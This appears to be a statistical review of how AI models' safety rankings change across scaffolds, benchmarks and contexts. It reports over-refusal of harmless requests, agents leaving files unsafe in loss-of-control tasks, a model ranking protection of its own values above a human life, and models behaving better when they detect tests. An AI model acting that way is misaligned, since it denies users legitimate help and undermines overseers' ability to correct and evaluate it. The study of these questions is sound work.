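The four setups allow a separate count in which the questions stay the same and the surrounding software changes. In the ReAct setup, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt. In the critic setup, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for problems such as bias and sycophancy, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce setup, the model split each task into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results. These setups are modest stand-ins for real agents. Where the study logged tool use in ReAct, the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the responses.

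| Non-sycophantic answers (%) | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

ReAct and the critic leave all ten pairs of models in the same order as direct use. Map-reduce reverses three pairs. GPT-5.2 and Mistral overtake Opus, and Mistral also overtakes DeepSeek. Only the reversal between Opus and GPT-5.2 passes the 1.64 rule, and it would fail after a correction for testing ten pairs.

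*Safety Under Scaffolding* gives most prominence to a different pair, Opus and Llama 4. Under map-reduce, Opus loses 16.8 points on sycophancy and Llama 4 gains 18.8, a difference of 35.6 points. This is strong evidence that nobody can predict the effect of map-reduce on one model from its effect on another. The interaction is the largest in the sycophancy table, but it is ordinal because the two models don't change rank. Opus's lead shrinks from 38.0 points to 2.4, and Llama 4 is last in every setup.

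Map-reduce lowers Opus's rank most on over-refusal. By the same subtraction as before, its score falls from about 88% to 69%. Llama 4, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemini, which all trailed Opus in direct use, rise to between 84% and 93% and overtake it. GPT-5.2 also improves, but only to about the same level as Opus.

The study's overall averages hide another reversal, between Opus and Gemini. Gemini has the highest average in all four setups, including 89.6% in direct use against 85.2% for Opus. But Gemini's average leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark on which every other model scored lowest. On the three benchmarks that both models completed, Opus leads by about 94% to 90% in direct use and also leads with ReAct and the critic, but it trails by about 79% to 90% with map-reduce.

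Part of the map-reduce effect comes from a specific fault. When the software splits a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually leaves out the answer options. To see how much this mattered, the study gave five models 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA under three conditions:

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
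| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Llama 4 overtakes Mistral and DeepSeek under ordinary map-reduce. When the options are restored, Mistral moves back ahead of Llama 4, which leads DeepSeek by only two answers. So the reversal with Mistral depends on the missing options, and the reversal with DeepSeek may be noise. A developer who restored the options would get almost the same ranking as in direct use. The top two models are in the same order in all three columns.

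Changing the instructions can also move scores a long way with little effect on rank. Under the strictest instructions to review answers for bias, all six models scored worse on BBQ, with losses from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. Llama 4 passed GPT-5.2, but the other 14 pairs of models kept their order. Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, Llama 4's by 18.7 points, and only DeepSeek and Mistral swapped order.

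### What the variance shares add

The study also divides the variance in all 60,112 responses among models, benchmarks and setups.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Setup by benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model by setup | 0.5 |
| Setup | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 77.6 |

The remainder is large because each response is scored only as safe or unsafe, and most of the variation is between single responses from the same model on the same benchmark. The paper stresses that the choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the choice of setup, but neither main effect can change the models' order. The relevant comparison for rank is between the model's 1.5% share of the variance and the shares of the two interactions that involve the model, 1.9% and 0.5%.

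The paper concludes from the 1.9% figure that the models' safety rankings depend on the benchmark. The counts support this for over-refusal but hardly at all for the other three benchmarks. Some of the interaction also comes from scores being more spread out on some benchmarks than on others, which can't reverse the models' order. For example, in direct use, the gap between the best and worst models was 6.6 points on BBQ and 38.0 on sycophancy.

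The study's generalizability coefficient, calculated from the five models with complete data, treats the four benchmarks and four setups as samples from larger sets. The coefficient is 0.251. If the assumptions of the reversal-rate formula hold, four new benchmarks in four new setups would reverse the order of about 42% of model pairs relative to the present averages. The coefficient's 95% interval, 0.000 to 0.879, corresponds to reversal rates from 50% down to 16%.

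More testing would help only slowly. Using 12 benchmarks and eight setups would require 96 combinations per model instead of 16, and the projected coefficient of 0.51 still implies a reversal rate of 33%. The projection also depends on the original estimate, and five models are too few to make that estimate precise. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and it was 0.00 before the study excluded about 2,700 faulty records.

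### Radiology questions in six conditions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models from seven families the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in six conditions, which makes 40,800 combinations of model, question and condition. The models answered from memory, or with a clinician's explanation that supported the right answer, that explanation plus a distracting sentence, one of two kinds of retrieved reference material, or as much retrieved text as they could take in. Radiologists had labelled the wrong options that could lead to serious harm, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error.

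The condition accounted for 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, the model's family for 8%, and the interaction between family and condition for 4%. Wind and colleagues conclude that clinical safety depends more on the deployment than on the model. That is a fair conclusion for predicting how many errors a hospital will see, but it doesn't imply that the choice of model matters less in some conditions than in others, or that models change rank. The clinician's explanations cut the average high-risk error rate from 12.0% to 2.6%, and all 34 models improved.

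The 4% interaction is also weak evidence of reversals. It concerns families, and scatter among the models within each family could produce an interaction of that size. The residual 43% of the variance combines lasting differences between models of the same family with any changes in their order. The typical standard deviation within a family also fell from 3.8 points to 1.0 when models had the clinician's explanation. At an error rate of 2.6%, a model makes about five high-risk errors in 200 questions, so one or two questions can decide its rank.

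Another result from Wind and colleagues comes closer to a crossover. They counted cases of dangerous overconfidence, in which a model repeatedly chose the same clinically risky wrong option. When the models received a report from a multi-step search instead of answering from memory, 14 had fewer such cases and 18 had more, while the average stayed at 8.0%. The better condition therefore depends on the model, but the models may still rank in the same order under both conditions, as with the plain and disguised requests earlier.

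This is the more useful result for a hospital that has already chosen a model, because the hospital needs to know whether adding the search will make that model safer. The average over 34 models does not show this.

### Weaknesses that all models share

On each of fifteen of the radiology questions, more than half of the models made high-risk errors when they answered from memory. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 chose a high-risk option. A generally safe model will look alarming on these questions, but so will its competitors, so a buyer gains nothing by switching. The high error rate comes from the questions, which makes it a main effect of scenario.

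*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents on 157 simulated office jobs in which a user's requests began harmlessly and later included an unsafe one. The agents worked with real files in an isolated workspace. An agent failed only if it left a file in an unsafe state, whatever it told the user. The overall failure rate was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%.

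In jobs that tested for loss of control over AI systems, the average failure rate was 93.3%, and no model's rate was below 70%. Haiku, the safest model overall, therefore failed often here too, which is consistent with its good overall result. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the other eight models can be at most 30 points worse than Haiku in this category, compared with up to 72 points overall, so the gaps must shrink even if every model keeps its rank. A reversal would require a model with a worse overall record to fail less often than Haiku in this category, and neither the average nor the 70% lower bound shows that any did.

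Even without settling how the nine models rank, a developer can firmly conclude that none of them is safe to use unsupervised for jobs of this kind.

Bisconti and colleagues also ran some models in other agent software. Haiku's failure rate in Claude Code was 24.4%, close to its rate in the benchmark's own software. GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time in Codex, less often than any of the nine models did in the benchmark's own software. These results do not establish a reversal in GPT-5.3's favour, because the two models were running in different programs. Codex also made GPT-5.3 less likely to carry out harmless tasks, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to do something unsafe. A proper comparison would run both models in the same software and report their success on harmless tasks alongside their failures.

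### Risk categories in a Chinese benchmark

A common question about reversals is whether the safest model overall is also the safest for each type of risk. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that could help answer it. The benchmark has 538 plain risky queries in Chinese, covering seven risk categories, and 8,877 disguised versions of them. Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 each answered both the plain and the disguised queries, giving 37,660 responses in total.

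The models' rates of unsafe responses ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% on plain queries and from 11.68% to 30.05% on disguised ones. Disguising the queries made every model less safe, since the lowest rate on disguised queries is well above the highest on plain ones. It also widened the gap between the safest and least safe models from 2.4 to 18.4 percentage points. Both changes could occur without any two models changing rank.

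The plain queries are nearly useless for ranking the models by category. Out of 538 responses, the best model gave about 5 unsafe ones and the worst about 18. Divided evenly among seven categories, that is between one and three per category for each model, so a single response could reverse the order of two models.

The disguised queries provide more data, averaging nearly 1,300 per category for each model. If they were independent, a gap of 5 points between two models with unsafe rates around 20% would be about three standard errors. But Yang and colleagues derived them all from 269 specific risks, or about 38 per category. If a model treated every query about the same risk alike, the standard error of the gap would be about 9 points instead of 1.6, and a 5-point reversal could easily be due to chance. The true standard error is somewhere between the two, and a tester could estimate it by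 resampling whole risks instead of single queries.

Unreliable judging also complicates comparisons by category. Yang and colleagues tested seven automated safety judges and found that their reliability varied by category. If a judge misses more of one model's unsafe responses than another's in a single category, it can reverse the models' ranking in that category alone. For their own labels, the researchers combined the verdicts of several models and had three safety experts check samples without seeing those verdicts.

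## Reversals in honesty, risk-taking and other traits

Across three simulated tasks involving risky decisions, five of six models kept the same order from most to least cautious. The sixth, Grok 4, took the most risks in one task and the fewest in the other two. When agents are compared on working habits, such as how much they plan, roughly a third of model pairs probably change order from one task to another. There is too little evidence on honesty to give a comparable figure.

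### Risk-taking in three tasks

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave each of the six models 100 trials of each task. In the drone task, the model steered a drone across a grid while a hidden wind pushed it off course. In the triage task, it watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and then assigned an urgency level. In the investment task, it studied recent prices and divided its money among three assets, one of them much more volatile than the others.

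In every trial the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100, which let Sun and colleagues distinguish failing to detect a danger from detecting it and going ahead anyway. They put each decision on a five-step scale from cautious to risk-taking, then fitted a curve for the expected decision at each level of rated danger. A model's risk attitude is the average height of its curve. Neither end of the scale is better in itself, so the ranks below run from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (most willing to take risks).

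| Task | 1 (most cautious) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (most risk-taking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Triage | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |
| Investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

Grok's move from last place to first reverses its order with all five other models. So the same 5 of the 15 pairs reverse between the drone task and triage as between the drone task and investment, and none reverse between triage and investment. The other models each shift by one place only because Grok moves past them.

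Across the three comparisons between tasks, pairs of models reverse order in 10 of 45 cases, or 22%. All 10 reversals are among the 15 cases that include Grok, so no pair has a rate near the 22% average. Someone choosing between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 can expect Sonnet to be more cautious in all three tasks, but someone choosing between Sonnet and Grok needs to know what the model will be used for. A buyer who wanted caution and tested only the drone task would have ruled out Grok first, although it was the most cautious model in the other two tasks.

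Sun and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 1.00, or perfect agreement, for the five models other than Grok. With Grok included, W is 0.62, and the agreement is no longer significant by the same test (p is about 0.10). The agreement among the five is too strong to be a product of the choice to exclude Grok, although leaving out an awkward model after seeing the results is usually a bad sign. If the rankings on the three tasks were random, the chance of five particular models coming out in the same order on all three would be 1 in 14,400. Even if the researchers could leave out any one of the six, the chance would be at most 1 in 2,400.

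The ranks come without confidence intervals. The scores of the five consistent models are probably fairly precise, since large sampling errors would have scrambled their order, but Grok's may not be. Sun and colleagues repeated identical trials and checked how often each model made its most common decision among trials it had rated as similarly dangerous. Grok did so 78% of the time in the drone task, 66% in triage and 97% in investment, for an average of 80%. The other five models averaged between 88% and nearly 100%.

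Averaging over 100 trials removes much of this inconsistency. Whether that is enough depends on how far apart the models are, and together they covered only a narrow part of the range found among 100 human participants who did the same tasks. A modest error could therefore move Grok past several other models at once. Sun and colleagues have published the individual trial results, so anyone could resample them to see how often Grok still comes last in the drone task.

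The drone score also has a weakness as a measure of caution. It compares how often a model moves up or down with how often it moves forward while the wind is blowing, and treats vertical moves as careful corrections. But the wind in this simulation pushes the drone horizontally, and vertical moves can't cancel that. They do help the drone get round walls, so a model may seem cautious because it takes long detours, or bold because it finds short routes. Part of Grok's reversal could therefore be a difference in navigation.

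The danger ratings are also made at different times. In triage and investment, the model rates the danger as it decides, but in the drone task it does so only after finishing, when it knows how many times it crashed. In all three tasks, the risk score averages the curve over every level of danger from 0 to 100, including levels the model may never have reported. If a model rated almost every flight as dangerous, much of its score would be extrapolated.

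However, the other five models rank in the same order in the drone task as in triage and investment, which would be unlikely if the drone score had nothing to do with caution. The score probably does measure caution to some extent, and Grok is probably an exception either in how it takes risks or in how it flies the drone.

In the same trials, Sun and colleagues also measured risk sensitivity, meaning how sharply a model's decisions change as the danger it perceives rises. The models' ranking on this measure varied from task to task and was less stable than their ranking on average caution. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ranking depends partly on how each task spaces out its options. So a claim that one model is "more careful about risk" than another may hold across tasks if it means that the model chooses safer options overall, but may fail if it means that the model reacts more strongly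 to danger.

### Honesty

The closest thing to a count of reversals in honesty comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, where one of ten pairs of models changed order between TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark, possibly by chance. The two reversals between multiple-choice and open-ended sycophancy questions may also have been due to chance.

These results don't cover lying under pressure, admitting ignorance or reporting truthfully on one's own actions, including mistakes made as an agent. They therefore can't show whether a model that resists flattery is also honest in those situations. To count reversals, a tester would have to score the same models in each situation, preferably with the same judges.

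In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on honesty, sycophancy, risk-taking and implicit bias to see whether a model's answers to a questionnaire predict its own behaviour. Their results don't supply the missing count, because the study had a different aim and used only one honesty task, a two-stage test of how well a model's stated confidence is calibrated.

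For each model, the researchers created about 54 conditions by varying the system prompt, the randomness settings and the attitude that the questionnaire asked about. They then correlated questionnaire answers with behaviour across those conditions. When the questionnaire and the honesty task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.67 across the models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was −0.73, so that model tended to behave less honestly in conditions where it reported a more favourable attitude to honesty. The relation between questionnaire answers and behaviour differs between models, but these correlations don't show which of two models is more honest, or whether their ranking changes between scenarios.

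Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether a model's behaviour repeats when it meets the same conditions in a new conversation. The behaviour repeated almost perfectly for implicit bias, partly for honesty and not at all for sycophancy. A ranking of models on sycophancy can still be meaningful if their ranges don't overlap. If model F gives in to the user in 10 to 20% of cases, depending on the conversation, and model G in 60 to 70%, then F is less sycophantic every time, even if nobody can predict where either model will fall within its range.

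The finding matters more for models whose ranges overlap. If F's range were 10 to 40% and G's were 20 to 50%, a tester who held one conversation with each could easily find G less sycophantic. A second tester might find the opposite and conclude that some difference between the two tests had reversed the ranking. Ranking such models requires many separate conversations, because one conversation, however long, samples only one point in a model's range.

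### Agreeableness and working habits

Psychologists usually measure agreeableness with questionnaires. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. They used the answers to profile each model on 20 dimensions, including agreeableness, conscientiousness and dominance. Each model's profile had broadly the same shape in both languages, and repeated profiles of one model were much closer to one another than to those of other models.

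Two models with nearly equal agreeableness scores can change rank on that trait even if the overall shape of both profiles barely changes. In Shao and colleagues' data, agreeableness tended to be lower in Chinese than in English. An equal drop for every model would preserve the ranking, but the effect of language varied between models, so some pairs may have reversed.

Missing answers make such reversals hard to interpret. The models gave no valid answer to 17.2% of the questions in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. If Kimi-K2 ranked higher on a trait in one language, it could be because it answered a different set of questions. A tester can check this by scoring each model only on the questions it answered in both languages.

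A model's rating of its own agreeableness also probably doesn't predict much about what the model is like to work with. Zhao and colleagues compared self-ratings with the language the same models used when working as agents. Agents that often write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" should, if anything, rate themselves as more agreeable, but the correlation was −0.20 and not significant. So even if one model rated itself as more agreeable than another in every language, a user could not count on it to be more cooperative.

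Behaviour recorded during tasks is better evidence. Of the 118 features that passed Zhao and colleagues' test of consistency across tasks, 79 also distinguished models well enough to keep, and 31 of those describe what agents do rather than the words they use. For these 31, correlations between tasks range from 0.30 (the cut-off, taken from Mischel) to 0.71, with a median of 0.51. If the assumptions of the reversal-rate formula hold, 25% of model pairs would change order between two tasks on the most consistent feature, 33% on the median one and 40% on the least consistent. The rate would be above 40% on the 61 features that were repeatable within a task but failed the consistency test.

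Noise explains few of the reversals. The reliability of the 31 features, estimated by splitting each model's runs on a task into two halves, ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. Correcting the median correlation for a reliability of 0.93 raises it from 0.51 to 0.55 and lowers the expected reversal rate from 33% to 31%.

The number of models that did both tasks varies from pair to pair, however. Zhao and colleagues correlated two tasks if at least four models had done both, and a correlation over four models can take almost any value by chance. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error, but a pair with four models in common gets as much weight as a pair with forty. The reversal rates above are therefore rough, and counting the reversals directly would be better.

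There is also some doubt about what the features measure. A language model labelled each step of every run using a published list of behaviours, and a human labelled 56 of the same steps. Five of the 31 features record the share of an agent's labelled behaviour that was of a given type. The table lists all five, with names from the published list. The last column shows how well the two sets of labels agreed, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

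| Type of behaviour | Correlation between tasks | Expected reversal rate | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.71 | 25% | −0.06 |
| Planning | 0.52 | 33% | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.49 | 34% | 0.14 |
| Grounding | 0.33 | 39% | 0.11 |
| Retrieval | 0.31 | 40% | 0.43 |

Reflection gives the most stable ranking of models, but it is also the trait on which the language model's labels agree least with the human's. The two facts could be connected. The same language model labelled every task, so if it tends to mistake one agent's writing style for reflection, it will do so in all of them. That agent would then rank consistently high on reflection because of its writing style, even if it reflected no more than the others.

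The sample of human labels is too small to settle this, since the human found reflection in only six steps and the language model in two. Still, a high correlation between tasks shows only that models that score high on one task tend to score high on the other, not that the score measures the trait it is named after. The same is true of a benchmark meant to rank models on honesty.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using written text in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, with the task held closer to constant. They had each of nine models write 2,500 texts across 100 topics. The five contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and no stated format. The researchers scored every text on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness, and on six basic emotions, such as anger and fear.

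On none of these 11 traits did the nine models keep exactly the same order in all five contexts. Kendall's W averaged 0.66, where five unrelated rankings would give about 0.2. We can turn W into an average rank correlation between two contexts:

average rank correlation = (5 × 0.66 − 1) / 4 = 0.58

If scores are roughly normal, this corresponds to a reversal rate of about 30%, or 11 of the 36 possible pairs of nine models. That is close to the rate for agents' working habits.

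Most of these reversals would matter little in practice. The models' scores differed by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, and Trhlik and colleagues describe the differences as real but small. A publisher looking for the less angry of two models would hardly notice the difference between them. When scores are this close, small changes in score produce many changes in rank, so the 30% figure is a poor measure of how differently the models write.

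### When a model reorders its own preferences

The main experiments in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are about changes in the order of a single model's preferences, rather than changes in how models rank against each other. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of countries or pairs of outcomes, again in the five contexts. Each resulting ranking lists the countries or outcomes in one model's order of preference.

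As with the plain and disguised requests earlier, the items can change order between scenarios while the models stay in the same order. For example, two models could both prefer outcome X to outcome Y in a news article and Y to X in a Reddit post, even if the first model valued X more than the second model did in both.

The models' preferences changed a good deal with context. In the country experiment, each model compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture and which has the higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues then tested whether each model's choices on each question differed between two contexts, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, but rewording the instructions did so in only 3 of 30.

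Part of the change was common to all five models. Compared with its own average across contexts, each model favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North more when it had no stated format. To the extent that the models shifted by the same amount, this is a main effect of context and doesn't change which model favours the Global South most.

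When models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving money or a nuclear war taking place, each model's ranking stayed broadly similar across contexts. The average rank correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing its own values from being modified above preventing one person's death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for video scripts and in none of the remaining contexts.

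That finding is important for predicting what Sonnet 4.6 will do in different settings, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet gives more weight to its own preservation than Llama does, or whether the answer depends on the context. To find out, we would have to compare the two models' scores on the same outcome in each context.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied the method of asking instead of the context. Hung used five instruments, or prompt formats, to measure eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations and a change in human oversight. One asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict that choice. Two offered points in exchange for a rising penalty, described in numbers or in words, and recorded when the model stopped collecting them. The fifth asked directly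 how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the variance distinguishing one model from another lies in the three-way interaction of model, instrument and outcome. This is the part of a score that depends on the particular combination of all three. The figure comes from two variance components:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

The three-way interaction is a larger component than the model-by-outcome interaction, which is the part of a model's distinctive preferences that stays the same across instruments. In simulated data where the instruments made no difference, the same calculation gave 28% on average and less than 37% in 95% of cases, so the observed result is well above what noise would produce.

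The 87.6% figure can't show that models nearly always change rank when the instrument changes, because Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument to the same mean and spread. This made the five instruments comparable, since each produces scores in its own units. But if one model were more willing than another to accept all 15 outcomes, standardising would erase the difference. The main effect of model is therefore zero by construction, and the analysis has no overall ranking of models that an instrument could reverse.

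A narrower comparison between models survives. We can ask which of two models places human oversight higher among its own preferences, and whether the answer depends on the instrument. Hung's separate analysis of each outcome gives the share of the variance between models that changes with the instrument. Subtracting that share from 1 gives an estimate of the correlation between instruments, and so an expected reversal rate:

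| Outcome | Share that changes with the instrument | Expected reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 24% | 22% |
| Receiving criticism | 33% | 27% |
| Properties of a successor model | 56% | 35% |
| Shutdown | 87% | 46% |
| Deletion of the model's weights | 100% | 50% |

For shutdown and the deletion of weights, how the models compare on one instrument barely predicts how they will compare on another. For human oversight, the comparison is about as stable as it would be between two scenario families with a correlation of 0.76. These rates come from only five models, so the variance between models could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 8 times its estimate, and the order of the rows is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

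The five models also had similar profiles over the 15 outcomes. Averaged over the instruments, these profiles correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95. Small differences between models make the interaction look large in comparison, so a more varied group might have given a figure below 87.6%. However, the estimate stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed single models, single instruments or a group of four outcomes.

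The instruments also changed the order of preference among outcomes in ways the models shared, and such shared shifts leave the models in the same order relative to one another. They accounted for 29.7% of the total variance, more than the 18.6% in the three-way interaction. Averaged over the models, the forced choice and the verbal cost scale gave slightly opposite orders of the outcomes, with a correlation of −0.29, but Hung warns that a mistake in the scale's wording could have produced the negative sign.

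Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8 and two open-weight models because too many of their answers were unusable. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and when the instrument called for an exchange rate, every scorable answer it gave was exactly zero. Such answers give no order of preference, so Claude's preferences on that instrument can't be compared with its preferences on the others.

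## Why models trade places, and whether the pattern is stable

Two models that are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can still trade places if one refuses more readily, because that model will do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Reversals could also come from gaps in safety training, differences in capability, or models recognizing that they are being tested, although the evidence for these causes is weaker. A reversal can help someone choose between models only if it recurs in new scenarios of the same kinds.

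### Different thresholds for refusal

Signal detection theory separately measures how well someone distinguishes two things and how readily they report one of them. Applied to refusals, it treats a model as if it rated the harmfulness of every request and refused whenever the rating passed a threshold. The standard version assumes that the ratings of harmful and harmless requests are both normally distributed, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages in standard deviations, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages, so a model with a lower c refuses more readily.

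Suppose a strict model and a lenient model both have a d′ of 2. If the midpoint is 0, harmless requests have an average rating of −1 and harmful ones +1. The strict model refuses anything rated above −0.5, so it refuses 93% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones. The lenient model refuses anything rated above +0.5, so it refuses 69% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones.

| Desired behaviour (%) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
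|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 93 | 69 |
| Lenient model | 69 | 93 |

The two models recognise harm equally well, but the strict model would lead by 24 points on a test with only harmful requests. On a test with only harmless requests, the lenient model would lead by the same margin.

When d′ differs as well, we can work out which pairs reverse. Let z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Then

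z(harmful requests refused) = d′/2 − c

z(harmless requests answered) = d′/2 + c

On this scale, d′/2 is a model's average over the two families, and its threshold c is its interaction. Two models therefore trade places when their thresholds differ by more than half the difference in their d′ values. If one model has a d′ of 3 and the other a d′ of 2, their thresholds must differ by more than 0.5 for them to trade places.

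Thresholds can explain reversals between a family where refusing is right and one where it is wrong, but not between two kinds of harmful request, because the stricter of two equally discerning models should do better on both. The same reasoning applies to agents deciding whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) counts acting when the agent should as a hit and acting when it shouldn't as a false alarm. An agent that is slow to act will do well where it should ask permission first and badly where it should proceed without asking.

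In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured both quantities in 13 models under 72 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's request. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. Three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30, so their discriminability scores (d′) are not comparable with the others.

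System prompts mainly changed the refusal threshold, c. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with the average d′ of 2.37, that drop raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More specific instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, without a significant change in d′.

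A shared system prompt that shifts every model by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Rank depends on how far apart the models' own thresholds are, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's test statistics allow an estimate of that spread. The effect of more specific instructions (F = 33.67) implies a residual variance of about 0.0158. With 24 conditions per model, the F of 395 for differences between models then gives a threshold variance of 395 × 0.0158/24, or 0.26, and a standard deviation of 0.51. The standard deviation of d′/2 is smaller, at 0.43. If thresholds and d′/2 are unrelated, scores on harmful and harmless requests correlate at about −0.17, and about 55% of model pairs trade places between the two kinds of request.

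Some of that variation in thresholds is probably stylistic. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals, so a model that met a harmful request with a safe alternative or a clarifying question would look lenient. About a third of all responses were clarifying questions. Also, the language model that classified the responses agreed with a human rater on only 68.6% of a sample of 105.

In the largest reversal in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, GPT-5.2 beat Llama 4 on sycophancy and truthfulness but refused 57% of harmless requests, compared with 22% for Llama 4. A stricter threshold alone doesn't explain this, because it would also have made GPT-5.2 refuse more of the harmful requests. GPT-5.2's overall score implies that it refused about 91% of those, compared with 94% for Llama 4. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for GPT-5.2 and 2.3 for Llama 4, so GPT-5.2 was worse at distinguishing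 harmful from harmless requests on that benchmark.

### Gaps in safety training

Developers teach models to refuse partly by training them on examples, and no set of examples covers every kind of scenario. Suppose one developer trains mostly on single harmful requests, while another includes agent tasks in which the harmful step comes late. The first developer's model may rank higher on single requests and the second's on agent tasks, although refusing is right in both. If training coverage is the cause, training a model further on the kind of scenario it handles worse should improve its rank there and have little effect on its rank elsewhere.

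Two related models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's data provide some evidence that training in one area can affect performance in another. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Llama 3.3 70B further on the output of its reasoning model R1. On the same 850 requests, the original had a d′ of 2.29 and DeepSeek's version 0.98. With thresholds at the midpoint, they would handle 87% and 69% of requests correctly. The extra training was meant to improve reasoning, so the two models may well rank in the opposite order on mathematics. But this is only one pair of models, and the training could have changed much more than the range of scenarios in which the model refuses.

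Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar effect on style. They think training for agent work rewards carrying out a plan in few words over conversing, which would explain why newer models plan more and say "we" and "please" less. Their evidence is a correlation with release date, but developers changed many other things over the same period. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model to refuse in different scenario families, then score both copies on both families.

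### Capability that helps and hurts

A more capable model may recognize disguised harmful requests that fool a weaker one, and so refuse more of them. But it may also finish harmful agent tasks that the weaker model would abandon halfway. The weaker model then looks safer on agent tasks only because it is less competent. If this explains a reversal in rank, the reversal should shrink when the tester counts only tasks whose harmless versions both models can complete.

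Gupta and Tanwisuth's data give fairly direct evidence that capability helps. Llama 3.3 70B had a d′ of 2.29, compared with 1.79 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The larger Gemma 4 model had a d′ of 3.02, and the smaller one had 2.82. But a higher d′ improves scores on both harmful and harmless requests, so a difference in d′ alone can't make two models trade places from one type of request to the other.

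The evidence that capability hurts safety is only suggestive. Zhao and colleagues found that agents that succeeded more often also planned more (a correlation of 0.38) but used less cooperative language (−0.31). By the reversal-rate formula, about 60% of model pairs would rank in opposite orders on task success and cooperative language. But both measures come from the same runs rather than from different scenario families, and cooperative language is not a measure of safety. Release date could also explain part of the negative correlation, since newer models use much less cooperative language.

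### Recognising a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it should lead on obvious tests and may fall behind on realistic scenarios. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have published transcripts in which models write that a scenario looks like a test. These transcripts show that models sometimes recognise tests, but they don't show that this changes how models rank.

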